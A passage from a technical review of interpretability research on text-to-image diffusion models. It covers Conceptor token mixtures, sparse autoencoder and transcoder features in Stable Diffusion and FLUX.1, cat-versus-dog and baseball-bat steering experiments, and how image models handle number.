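A small network $f$ computes each weight from the token's own vector:

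$$\alpha=f(w)=\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 w))$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. To train $f$, Chefer and colleagues add noise to the 100 pictures and have Stable Diffusion predict that noise from "a photo of a" followed by the pseudo-token. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(w^*_N))\|^2+0.001\,\big(1-\cos(w^*,w^*_N)\big)$$

The first term is the usual denoising error, where $w^*_N$ is the sum over all candidate tokens. The second term favors a 50-token sum that points in the same direction as the full sum, so that dropping the other tokens changes little.

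The substitutes work well. Across 188 concepts, ranging from animals and professions to "elegance on a plate", the average CLIP similarity between pictures made with the pseudo-token and pictures made with the original prompt was 86.2. The best rival method reached 83.0. On FID, which measures the distance between two sets of pictures, Conceptor scored 9.8 and the best rival 18.2, while two sets made from the original prompts differed by 7.1. People preferred Conceptor's word list to both an automatic caption and a rival method's list in 70% of 160 responses. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure with new pictures, about eight of the top ten tokens for a concrete concept came up again.

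The concept "president" consisted largely of Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon, Lincoln, Clinton and Washington. "Rapper" included Tupac, Drake and Eminem, and "composer" included Schubert, Beethoven and Chopin. In one picture of a president, lowering the weight of "Trump" produced a man who looked like Obama. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a different text encoder, also produced a list of mostly American presidents.

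A second procedure finds the tokens that a single picture depends on. It removes one token at a time, regenerates the picture from the same seed, and discards the token if CLIP rates the new picture as nearly identical to the old one. For some pictures, only two tokens remain.

| Picture | Remaining tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Sweet peppers | fingers, pepper |
| Camel | giraffe, cashmere |
| Snake | twisted, gecko |
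| Snail | ladybug, winding |
| Chair | stool, cello |

These pairs are hard to predict from the meanings of the words. The fingers supply the shape of the peppers, and the cashmere supplies the camel's colour and texture. For "painter", 67 of 100 pictures needed the name of at least one famous artist, and taking the names out changed or removed the painting in the picture.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem for the view that the model only associates words with visual features. Conceptor finds one weighted combination of tokens that produces the pictures, but the model needn't use that combination itself. With 5,000 candidate vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions, many different sets of weights give the same sum. Conceptor settles on one of them partly because $f$ gives similar weights to tokens with similar vectors, so once "Obama" helps, "Biden" and "Nixon" are likely to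 get weight too. The pseudo-token even denoises pictures of a concept slightly better than the concept's own word does, so the two can't be the same.

Chefer and colleagues also report that the pictures changed greatly when they deleted the famous names from the sum, but deleting any group of heavily weighted tokens might do that. The change from Trump to Obama is better evidence, because particular people's features appeared in a picture whose prompt named nobody. Stable Diffusion's "president" therefore does poorly on the test of variety. "Cat" may not have the same problem, because few individual cats are famous.

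### Layout before the first step is complete

Conceptor works on the input to the text encoder and treats everything after that as a black box. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) looked inside the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate sparse autoencoders, each with 5,120 features, on three of its blocks at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. To name the features, a program detected and outlined objects in finished pictures, then gave a feature an object's name if the two covered sufficiently similar areas.

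They tried to use these names to predict where things would appear in the finished image. For each cell of the image grid, they took the strongest features, turned their names into word vectors, and compared the result with a noun from the prompt. Cells with a close match formed the predicted outline of whatever the noun named. They used activations from the first step, when the denoiser's prediction of the picture is still blurry.

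The predicted outlines overlapped the real ones with a score of about 0.26. The score is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so for outlines of equal size, 0.26 means that about 41% of each lies inside the other. This match is rough, and without a baseline, such as a guess that puts every object where it usually appears, it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the activations. In the examples, though, the features show roughly where the men and the palm trees will be. The score had nearly stopped rising by the middle step. Later changes refined the outlines. For instance, the outline of a church came to exclude its doors and windows.

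To find out whether the features also control the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is what a block adds to the activations at cell $(i,j)$, the edit is

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\sum_{c}f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter}\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij}-\sum_{c}f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The $f_c$ are the directions of all features labeled with the object's name, and $\beta_{ij}$ sets the strength. To change the style, they added a single feature, such as one for a cartoon look, across the whole picture. They made each kind of edit early, midway, or late in the process.

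| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeds | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

An object placed at random would land in the correct quarter of the image 25% of the time. LPIPS, reported here for the style edits, measures how different two pictures look. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the style, middle ones changed the style without rearranging the scene, and late ones altered only fine texture. By the middle stage, the positions of objects were fixed, but the objects in those positions could still change. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left at this stage, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into a second book.

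The pattern is convincing, but I would not lean on the exact percentages.

The placement edits were ten times stronger in the early stage than in the middle one, so stage and strength both varied. A style edit counted as a success if CLIP similarity to the style rose at all, which might happen about half the time with a random change. Tinaz and colleagues compared the placement edits with random guessing, not with equally strong edits in an arbitrary direction.

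They illustrate the method with the prompt "An apple in a basket". After the edit, the picture contains several apples, all in the bottom-right quarter. The apple features evidently control where apples appear, but strengthening them over a region doesn't determine how many appear.

### Moving features between pictures

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, had earlier applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one to four steps. They trained the autoencoders on one-step generation, using 1.5 million prompts. The same autoencoders also reconstructed activations well in four-step generation and in the ordinary SDXL model over 20 steps, so the features are not an artefact of one-step generation.

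Their main test transfers features between two pictures that start from the same noise. One prompt is for a cute little pig with big eyes and the other is for a bunny with the same description. A segmentation program outlines both animals. The researchers then regenerate the bunny picture, subtracting some of the features found inside the bunny's outline and adding some from inside the pig's. The new animal has visual traits of both. Across nine kinds of edit, such as changing an object, a colour or a background, sparse autoencoder features allowed finer control than single neurons or whole activations did. The test set included only pairs in which both original pictures matched their prompts, so the results measure control over successful pictures and provide little evidence about why others fail.

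Surkov and colleagues also found that the blocks of the denoiser have different roles. One mostly affected composition. Features from a second worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, and features from a third worked best for colour, background and style. Tinaz and colleagues, by contrast, could read the layout from all three blocks they examined. The two results are compatible because a block can contain information about the layout while doing little to determine it.

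### Concepts that models omit or exaggerate

A different use of sparse autoencoders starts from finished pictures. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned images from the web and had four models draw the captions: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, a network that learned to analyse images without labels, and broke its activations down into 32,000 features. For each feature $k$ they computed

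$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\text{average strength in generated images}-\text{average strength in real images}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The researchers call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9.

All four models suppressed the white areas of documents, even when the caption asked for them. The models also suppressed bird feeders and DVDs, and exaggerated palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadows under animals, which came out nearly black. Some gaps were specific to one model. Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three drew. The mismatch was generally worse for concepts that were rarer in the real images.

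The features come from DINOv2, so they describe the generated images, not the internal states of the models. A low score also doesn't always indicate a fault in the model. For example, a web caption may not mention the bird feeder in its photograph. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 correlate at 0.82, although the two versions have different text encoders. Their correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky are below 0.5. The text encoder is therefore probably not the main source of these omissions, at least in Stable Diffusion. The training data and the denoiser are more likely sources.

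A close match isn't always evidence of a concept either. Bohacek and colleagues found that some of the generated images closest to their originals were near-copies of common templates, such as standard product pictures of clothing. A model can reproduce those without a general concept of a shirt.

### How the dictionary shapes the answer

All these methods describe a model in terms of a dictionary, and a different dictionary can give a different description. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) built two kinds for FLUX.1: a sparse autoencoder, and a dictionary whose entries were actual activations from the data. The two scored about equally on an automatic test of how easy they were to interpret, but the first contained mostly concrete things such as hats and faces, and the second mostly colours, textures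 and regions. Whether someone concludes that FLUX.1 represents objects or only visual features could therefore depend on which dictionary they use. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can also learn noticeably different features from the same data when only the random seed changes, which is why Bohacek and colleagues used a variant that ties every feature to real examples.

A small dictionary may have a single feature for cats, while a larger one has separate features for tabby faces, cat ears and sleeping kittens. Because of this feature splitting, the number of features for a concept depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the model. Tinaz and colleagues also often saw several features active on the same bowl of food, and suggest that one might stand for "food" and another for "round". Other features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. With 10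 or 20 features active per cell, their dictionaries captured between 37% and 65% of the variance in the activations that had the prompt as input.

Researchers must then name the features. The program that Tinaz and colleagues used can only name objects it can detect, so it would label a feature for "three" or "left of" with whatever objects the feature happened to cover, or not label it at all. Shabalin and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write the descriptions, and they warn that these may focus on something simple like colour. Their steering tests show that a label can suggest a broader effect than the feature has. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

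Conceptor seems to avoid this problem because its features are words, but a word can mean something else inside a mixture. For example, "link" on its own makes Stable Diffusion draw Link, the video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides.

### Above the species: feline and canine

Cats, lions and lynxes are all felines, and dogs, wolves and foxes are all canines. An image model might represent what each family has in common, or it might represent only six separate animals, some of which look alike. No direct test of this has turned up so far, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

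Conceptor breaks categories broader than a species into their members. "Bird", for example, becomes dove, quail, sparrow, hummingbird and finch, along with "beak" and "brown". This is weak evidence that the model lacks a general representation of birds, because a mixture that has to reproduce a varied set of bird pictures would probably name several species either way. The mixtures also readily draw on resemblances between animals from different families. When Chefer and colleagues applied the method to photographs of one particular dog, they got corgi, dachshund, beagle, chihuahua and Simba, the lion cub from the Disney film. For a picture of a camel, they got ostrich and cashmere.

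The experiments with partly noised pictures point the same way. When Sclocchi and colleagues added heavy noise to a picture of a leopard and had a model restore it, the result was a wolf rather than another big cat, though one animal proves little. The pig and bunny blend doesn't settle the question either. A model could put one animal's features on another if it had a shared template for mammals, but also if it merely had many interchangeable snouts and ears.

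*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) does predict a hierarchy, on theoretical grounds. Adding noise blurs the distribution of pictures. With little noise, the distribution has a separate peak for nearly every picture. As the noise increases, peaks merge, first into groups of similar pictures and then into broad classes, and these mergers form a tree. The peaks at some intermediate noise level correspond to what psychologists call the basic level, the one at which people naturally name things ("dog", rather than "collie" or "mammal"). On this account, "canine" might be a peak at slightly more noise than "dog".

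Wang and colleagues tested the idea only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Applying it to animals is difficult because peaks merge when pictures are similar, and a white cat on a white sofa may be closer to a white dog on the same sofa than to a lion. The tree could also exist without any internal state that represents canines, as could the transition that Sclocchi and colleagues measured.

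Most other work on hierarchies in image generation supplies the hierarchy instead of looking for one in the model. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) groups jay, macaw and bald eagle under "bird", but the groups come from CLIP similarities and their names from GPT-4o. *Show Me Examples* (2026) gives a diffusion model four example images and tests whether it can infer the intended level, for instance mammal, dog or bulldog. Success would show that a model can infer a level from examples, not that it already has a concept such as "canine". Such a category could also be in the text encoder. According to *Diffusion Lens* (2024), which generates images from the encoder's intermediate layers, concepts in Stable Diffusion's encoder emerge early and are refined layer by layer. Early layers may represent "lynx" only as some kind of cat, but that would be a fact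 about the encoder, not the denoiser.

### A test that would decide the matter

Two of the ingredients come from research on other kinds of model. *ExpertLens* (2025) looked for shared units in language models and found that 42% of the units common to "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also belong to "animal". The study compared such figures with those for shuffled pairings, such as "animal" with sock, shirt, jeans and jacket. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024) averages the vectors for several concepts to get the vector for their parent, so "mammal" lies midway between "cat" and "dog". Any vectors can be averaged, even those for a cat and a teapot, so the average is evidence only if it also works on an animal that wasn't used to compute it.

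So the test should leave out the house cat and the dog. Experimenters would record the denoiser's activations for lions, tigers, leopards and lynxes, and for wolves, foxes, jackals and coyotes, using only the patches that show the animal. Then they would compute

$$v=\text{mean(four wild felines)}-\text{mean(four wild canines)}$$

and add $v$ to the activations of a dog on a sofa while the model draws it. If the model represents felines as such, the dog should turn into a cat of some kind, and the sofa should stay.

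The eight wild species can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, only one of which follows the families. The other 34 divisions provide control directions, which the experimenters would scale to the same length as $v$. These controls test whether any strong push away from "dog" yields a cat, simply because cats appear in similar settings, such as on sofas. All the animals should stand on similar backgrounds to control for habitat, since wolves and lynxes both appear in snow. The text encoder may also already place "lion" near "lynx", so the words themselves could produce the result. To exclude that, the experimenters could take the activations from partly noised photographs, with an empty prompt.

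Working with averages also avoids having to choose a dictionary, though one could be used afterwards to find which features make up $v$. If $v$ turned the dog into a convincing cat and none of the controls did, this would be strong evidence for a shared representation of felines. If $v$ only gave the dog stripes, a tawny coat or a shorter muzzle, the model would more likely be representing separate animal parts that felines happen to share.

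## Cat and dog features inside FLUX.1

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in a model. It might find a feature for the word "dog" in one layer and a feature for cats in a later layer without showing whether the first affects the second. Mazur and colleagues traced such effects in FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX.1 trained further to generate an image in four steps. They found a feature for the word "dog" that suppresses features for cats. They turned some of the model's dogs into cats by changing this feature together with the features for dogs.

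### Transcoders

After joint attention, each double-stream block of FLUX.1 applies a feed-forward network, or MLP, to each word and each patch separately. The MLP makes it difficult to trace how an earlier feature affects a later one. A feature from a sparse autoencoder usually involves many of the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the effect can differ from input to input.

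A transcoder is a wider network that imitates the MLP while keeping only a few features active at a time:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad TC(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $z$ is the list of feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. For language models, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to minimise

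$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-TC(x)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term measures the error in predicting the MLP's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder's would measure the error in rebuilding its own input. The second term keeps most strengths at zero.

Each feature has an encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the output. If no attention lies between two features, the contribution of the earlier one, $i$, to the later one, $j$, is

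$$z_i\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big)$$

Suppose the earlier feature has strength 3 and decoder vector (0.8, 0.6), and the later one has encoder vector (1, −0.5). The product in brackets is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the contribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. An earlier feature with strength 2 and decoder vector (−0.6, 0.8) would contribute 2 × (−0.6 − 0.4) = −2 and so work against the later one. The product in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can learn something about a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a feature in GPT-2 and found that the tokens that would activate it most included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

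Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each of the two streams in the first 16 of FLUX.1's 19 double-stream blocks, making 32 transcoders in total. Each transcoder also received the current denoising step as an input, because activations change as the picture emerges. When they left this input out in two blocks, the text-stream transcoders had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

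*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models and found that many of their features were essentially copies of single neurons. In late layers, those features alone explained how well the transcoders reproduced the MLP's response to small changes. If the same is true of FLUX.1, some of its features may also be copies of single neurons. That would matter little for the experiments below, which depend on the effect of changing a feature.

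### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how earlier features add up to the value of one later feature, the target. The target might be a cat feature at one image patch in the first denoising step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method for language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Circuit Tracing*.

The researchers record everything that happens in the model up to that point. They then build a substitute that gives the same output on the same input but is simpler to take apart. It keeps the recorded attention weights and the recorded scale of each normalisation, and it replaces every MLP by its transcoder plus whatever error the transcoder made. With the set of active features also held fixed, every link is linear, so the target's value before ReLU is a plain sum:

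$$h^*=b^*+\sum_{s}A_s,\qquad A_s=z_s\,w_s\ \text{ for a feature } s$$

The sources include features, the transcoders' errors, and the original inputs (the encoded prompt and the noisy picture). The constant $b^*$ contains everything that doesn't depend on the sources. The weight $w_s$ includes all routes from the source to the target through the fixed attention, so a graph in FLUX.1 holds for one prompt and one step.

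Here is an invented example for a cat feature.

| Source | "a cat on a sofa" | "a dog on a sofa" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features for the word "cat" | 6.0 | 0 |
| A feature for the word "dog" | 0 | −3.0 |
| Features for the room | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum | 7.0 | −4.0 |
| Strength after ReLU | 7.0 | 0 |

On the dog prompt, the cat feature's strength would be zero even without the −3.0, because the remaining terms add up to −1.0. A researcher who looked only at strengths would miss that the word "dog" had lowered the cat feature's value, so Mazur and colleagues decompose the value before ReLU. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related difficulty in language models. A feature's inactivity can be important to the output, but their graphs show only active features by default.

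A graph for an image-stream target starts with about 10,000 sources because the same feature can act from many patches. Merging positions and dropping weak contributions leaves about 310. Building one graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

Features account for 84% of $h^*-b^*$ for text-stream targets, but only 46% for image-stream targets. For image-stream targets, another 30% comes from errors, including the combined effect of features too minor to trace further, 12% comes directly from the inputs, and the rest is lost in simplifying the graph. A graph for an image-stream cat feature could therefore miss an important influence.

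The fixed attention weights are a more serious limitation for studying binding, because a graph can show that information about "cat" reaches a certain patch but not why that patch attends to "cat" rather than "dog". Ameisen and colleagues found cases where this made a graph nearly useless. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but left out how the model recognised the correct option.

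Each graph describes a substitute for FLUX.1, so it needs to be checked against FLUX.1 itself. For 86 graphs, Mazur and colleagues removed each of the 30 most influential features in turn from the original model and measured how much the other 29 changed. They then compared the predicted and actual effects using rank correlation, where 1 means that both put the effects in the same order. The correlation averaged 0.68 for target features in the image stream and 0.55 for those in the text stream. Ameisen and colleagues got 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

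Replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, a harsher test, preserved the pictures' overall composition but lost fine detail. The average cosine similarity between the final latents was 0.78. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image classifier, where replacing only late layers did little harm and replacing every layer for every patch did more.

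So the graphs are good enough to suggest hypotheses, but the evidence has to come from the interventions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about language models. It argues that a traced circuit explains the substitute model first, but that the check is still partly independent if the effect appears in the original model's output. In the FLUX.1 interventions, a transcoder replaces only the MLP that contains the feature. The rest of the model runs as usual, including the 38 single-stream blocks that the graphs don't cover, and people judge the finished picture.

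### From dog to cat

Mazur and colleagues began with an image-stream feature for cats in layer 12. Its graph included a text-stream feature in layer 7 that had many negative connections and responded most strongly to the word "dog". They suspected that this feature keeps cats out of the image when the prompt is about dogs.

To test this, they wrote 12 scenes, each with a dog version and a cat version of the prompt, and generated every version with three seeds, for 36 pictures per condition. Three annotators compared each changed picture with the original from the same seed, without knowing what the researchers had done to it, and the majority judgment was used.

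The researchers multiplied feature strengths by factors far below zero, so "suppressing" a feature here means pushing hard in the opposite direction.

| Prompt | Intervention | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | Cat removed in 88.9% |
| Dog | Dog-token feature × −60 | Cat appears in 0% |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | Dog removed in 80.6%, cat appears in 2.8% |
| Dog | Dog features × −20, dog-token feature × −30 | Cat appears in 36.1% |

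Reversing the dog features removed 29 of 36 dogs but produced only one cat. If *cat* and *dog* were opposite ends of one scale inside the model, the reversal should have replaced the dogs with cats. The two concepts therefore have at least partly separate features, and removing one doesn't automatically produce the other.

The cat and dog features don't seem to be fully independent. The dog-token feature lowers the cat feature in the graph, and the only condition that reliably produced cats reversed the dog-token feature while also weakening the dog feature. Training might lead to this because a blurry four-legged shape in the first step could become either animal, and a network will make smaller errors if it lowers its prediction of a cat whenever the prompt contains "dog". The experiment covered only cats and dogs, so it doesn't show whether the dog-token feature also suppresses other animals.

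Reversing the dog-token feature alone never produced a cat. Mazur and colleagues had expected this, because other features carry most of the information about the dog. But the reversal may not have activated the cat features enough, or it may have activated them but the dog features, still at full strength, outweighed them.

The 36.1% is harder to interpret because the last condition both adds the dog-token feature and uses weaker factors. Multiplying the dog features by −60 may have removed the whole animal, while −20 may have left a vague animal that could become a cat on its own. No condition multiplies the dog features by −20 without other changes. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the result is evidence that the dog-token feature contributes, but that they did not test it in isolation.

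It is also unclear whether the dog-token feature is a "suppressor", as they call it. In the invented example, the feature contributed −3.0 to the cat feature. Multiplying its strength by −30 would turn that into +90, which would actively push towards a cat as well as remove the suppression. Setting the strength to 0 would have tested whether removing the suppression is enough for the cat to appear.

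The sample is small, too. Thirteen cats in 36 pictures is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 52%, and none in 36 with a rate of up to about 8%. These ranges treat the pictures as independent, but the pictures come from only 12 scenes. Even so, the difference between 13 cats and one is too large to be due to chance. The labels are also fairly reliable here, since a vision-language model judging the same pictures agreed with the annotators' majority in 88% of cases.

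The percentages concern only the animals, so they don't measure whether the scene around them survived, and the experiment included no arbitrary push of the same size for comparison. Strong pushes can do general damage: in the study's position experiments, factors of only ±30 on two features ruined most of the pictures. The closest thing to a control comes from an experiment on reflections in water. Multiplying a reflection feature by −30 removed or weakened many reflections, while doing the same to two features that the graph ranked far lower left all 85 pictures unchanged. (A feature that is barely active also gets a smaller push from the same factor, so this control is not perfect.)

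Mazur and colleagues found their cases by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, keeping a graph if it suggested something they could test. They did not choose cases based on whether the intervention later worked, which would have made the percentages meaningless. But cats and dogs may be an unusually clear pair, and the experiment can't show how often one concept inhibits another in FLUX.1.

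### When the word stops mattering

A two-stream model has features for "cat" in at least two places, on the words of the prompt and on the patches of the image. To see when each matters, Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image-stream features at each of the four steps and added up the attribution from each stream. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last.

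They repeated the analysis on FLUX.1[dev], which has the same architecture but takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40. They chose steps with matching amounts of noise. The table gives the share that comes from the image stream.

| Noise remaining | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| About 75% | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
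| About 50% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| About 25% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

The two FLUX models end up with almost identical shares. Their starting shares differ mostly because of six features that are barely active in FLUX.1[dev] at the first step. Without those six, the starting shares are 11.8% and 10.3%.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium moves in the same direction but only about half as far. At the first step, half of its attribution comes from the encoded prompt without passing through any text-stream feature, compared with about a quarter in the FLUX models. At the last step measured, this direct route still supplies 17%, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. Its denoiser evidently keeps using the prompt for longer. Its graphs are the least faithful of the three, so its exact percentages are less reliable.

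A low image share at the start is expected because the image is still pure noise. The graphs also imply that interfering with the text-stream features for "cat" should work in early steps but not in late ones. Mazur and colleagues tested this in FLUX.1[schnell] with 12 cat prompts and three seeds, multiplying those features by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two. The early intervention removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 pictures, and the late one removed it from none.

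This is the cleanest result in the study. Both conditions changed the same features by the same factor for the same number of steps, so general damage from strongly changing the features can't easily explain the difference. The vision-language model agreed with the annotators' majority on 94% of the pictures. The early intervention covered two steps, so it doesn't show whether the first step alone would have been enough. The test didn't include the other two models, so the evidence that the text matters early in them comes only from the graphs.

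The late failure shows that the cat in the image no longer depends on the word, though the cat might still be changeable by other means. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Tinaz and colleagues could still turn a teacup into a book halfway through generation by changing the image activations directly. By the time the text-stream cat features in FLUX.1 become irrelevant, the image stream presumably has its own representation of the cat, which is the relevant one for judging whether the model has a concept of what a cat looks like.

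The dictionaries partly show what that representation contains. In layer 6, the image-stream features that Mazur and colleagues picked out respond to things like vertical edges and red regions. In layer 12, some features respond to cat eyes, human noses, bicycles, or hands gripping an object, and a few respond to shadows and mirror reflections of any object. In layer 18, features respond to tiled walls, city scenes, or the surface on which objects stand.

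The text stream changes in the opposite direction. Its features in layer 6 respond to particular phrases, such as "crochet teddy bear". Most of those examined in layer 18 respond to the marker at the end of the prompt and carry hardly any content. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the image stream has absorbed the content by then. They examined only 256 of the 49,152 features in each of these dictionaries, chosen partly for how sharply they respond, so the findings describe the clearest features rather than typical ones.

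### A baseball bat and its associations

The cat experiments treat all features for "cat" as a group, but an experiment with baseball bats split such a group in two. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", one set contained five text-stream features that respond to the words "baseball bat", and the other contained five that respond to related words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove". Mazur and colleagues found the second set by looking for the most influential features in the graph that were not active on the words for the bat.

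The model supplied the associations with a glove and a batter itself. The prompt mentions neither, but these features must have been active somewhere in the text stream, because multiplying a strength of zero would have changed nothing.

Both sets came from the graph of a single prompt. Mazur and colleagues then multiplied them by −15 and applied them to 16 prompts with three seeds each, giving 48 pictures per condition.

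| Features suppressed | Shape kept, identity lost | Object replaced or removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words for the bat | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Associations | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the features for the words often replaced the bat with something related, such as a ball. Suppressing the associations left a plain wooden stick. With both sets suppressed, only one of the 48 pictures still contained a recognisable bat.

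The 87.5% figure depends heavily on who labels the pictures. By the vision-language model's labels, only 37.5% of the same pictures showed a lost identity, and the model labeled 53 of the 114 stick-like objects as clear bats. The three human labelers agreed with one another much more than the model agreed with them, which is a reason to prefer their labels. But deciding whether a smooth wooden stick is still a baseball bat is harder than deciding whether a picture contains a cat. Under either set of labels, suppressing the associations removed the identity more often than suppressing the words did.

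For *baseball bat* in FLUX.1, a core with associations around it fits this evidence better than a single feature or a loose collection of associations. The features for the words largely determine which object appears, and the associations make it a specific kind of object. Removing the associations should have removed the object if they were all there was, and should have changed little if the concept were a single feature.

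Amplifying association features, such as those for gloves and batters, can also make FLUX.1 draw a different meaning of an ambiguous word. Given the prompt "a bat", FLUX.1 drew the flying animal from all five seeds that Mazur and colleagues tried, although its graph contained features for both the animal and the sport. When they amplified the five association features across ten such prompts, a baseball bat or player appeared in 33% of pictures at a factor of 30 and in 70% at a factor of 100.

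Watercolour style also appears to have parts. The graph of a watercolour feature contained only features for things such as pastel colours, haze, steam and bright mixtures of colour, and none for the object in the picture. Strengthening five of these features together made the style looser, and weakening them made it more realistic, while the subject stayed the same. Mazur and colleagues present this as an illustration and did not use blind labels.

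Both sets of bat features are in the text stream, so some of the division between core and associations may come from T5, which was trained only on text. A comparable test for cats would look for the same division in the image stream. One set would contain features for the whole animal, and the other would contain features for its parts, such as the cat-eye feature in layer 12, and its usual surroundings. If the cat features are divided like the bat features, suppressing those for parts and surroundings should leave an animal that is cat-shaped but hard to identify, and suppressing those for the whole animal should replace the cat with another animal.

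## Counting up to ten

The experiments so far concern which objects appear in a picture, but a request for three cats also specifies how many. Number is harder to locate in a model than an animal is, because no single patch of the image shows it in the way that a patch can show a cat's ear.

### How people judge number

People can tell at a glance, without error, how many objects they are looking at if there are no more than about four. Psychologists call this subitizing. For larger sets, people estimate when they have no time to count. By Weber's law, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the number of objects, so estimates of twenty objects vary twice as widely as estimates of ten. Counting is slower but exact. A person says the number words in a fixed order, one for each object, and the last word is the total.

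In *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) use these abilities to interpret AI models' mistakes. A text-to-image model that could count would draw the right number every time. If it could only subitize, it would be exact up to four and unreliable above that. If it estimated, the number of items it drew would vary around the requested number, and would vary more for larger numbers. People show a similar pattern for apples and dots because human number sense responds to numerosity, the number of items in a set, whatever the items are. A model that had separately learned what "five apples" and "five butterflies" tend to look like could make different mistakes with each.

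Low accuracy above four doesn't rule out a sense of number, because estimates are often slightly off. Suppose that estimates of $n$ objects follow a bell curve centred on $n$, with standard deviation $wn$, and that the observer rounds to the nearest whole number. The probability of being exactly right is then

$$P(\text{exact})=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{wn}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $w$, the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise the observer is. Testolin and colleagues use $w=0.15$ for an ideal human observer. Such an observer would be right about five objects 50% of the time, about eight 32% of the time, and about ten 26% of the time.

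Crowding could lower accuracy even in a model that represented numbers perfectly. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, imagine a picture with room for $M$ separate objects, in which the model puts each of $n$ objects into one of these places at random. Two objects in the same place may merge into one. The probability that all of them stay separate is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{M}\right)$$

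With an invented value of $M=50$, this is 81% for five objects and 38% for ten. Merging can only reduce the number of objects in a picture, so it can't explain pictures with too many.

### Apples, people, butterflies and dots

Testolin and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Large, FLUX, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Each model made 100 pictures for every number from one to ten in four categories: apples, people, butterflies and dots. The researchers tuned an object detector on 4,000 pictures they had labeled by hand, then used it to count the objects. If the detector found nothing to count, they discarded the picture and prompted the model again, so the scores leave out these pictures.

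Besides accuracy, they report the normalized absolute error,

$$\text{NAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|G_i-T_i|}{T_i}$$

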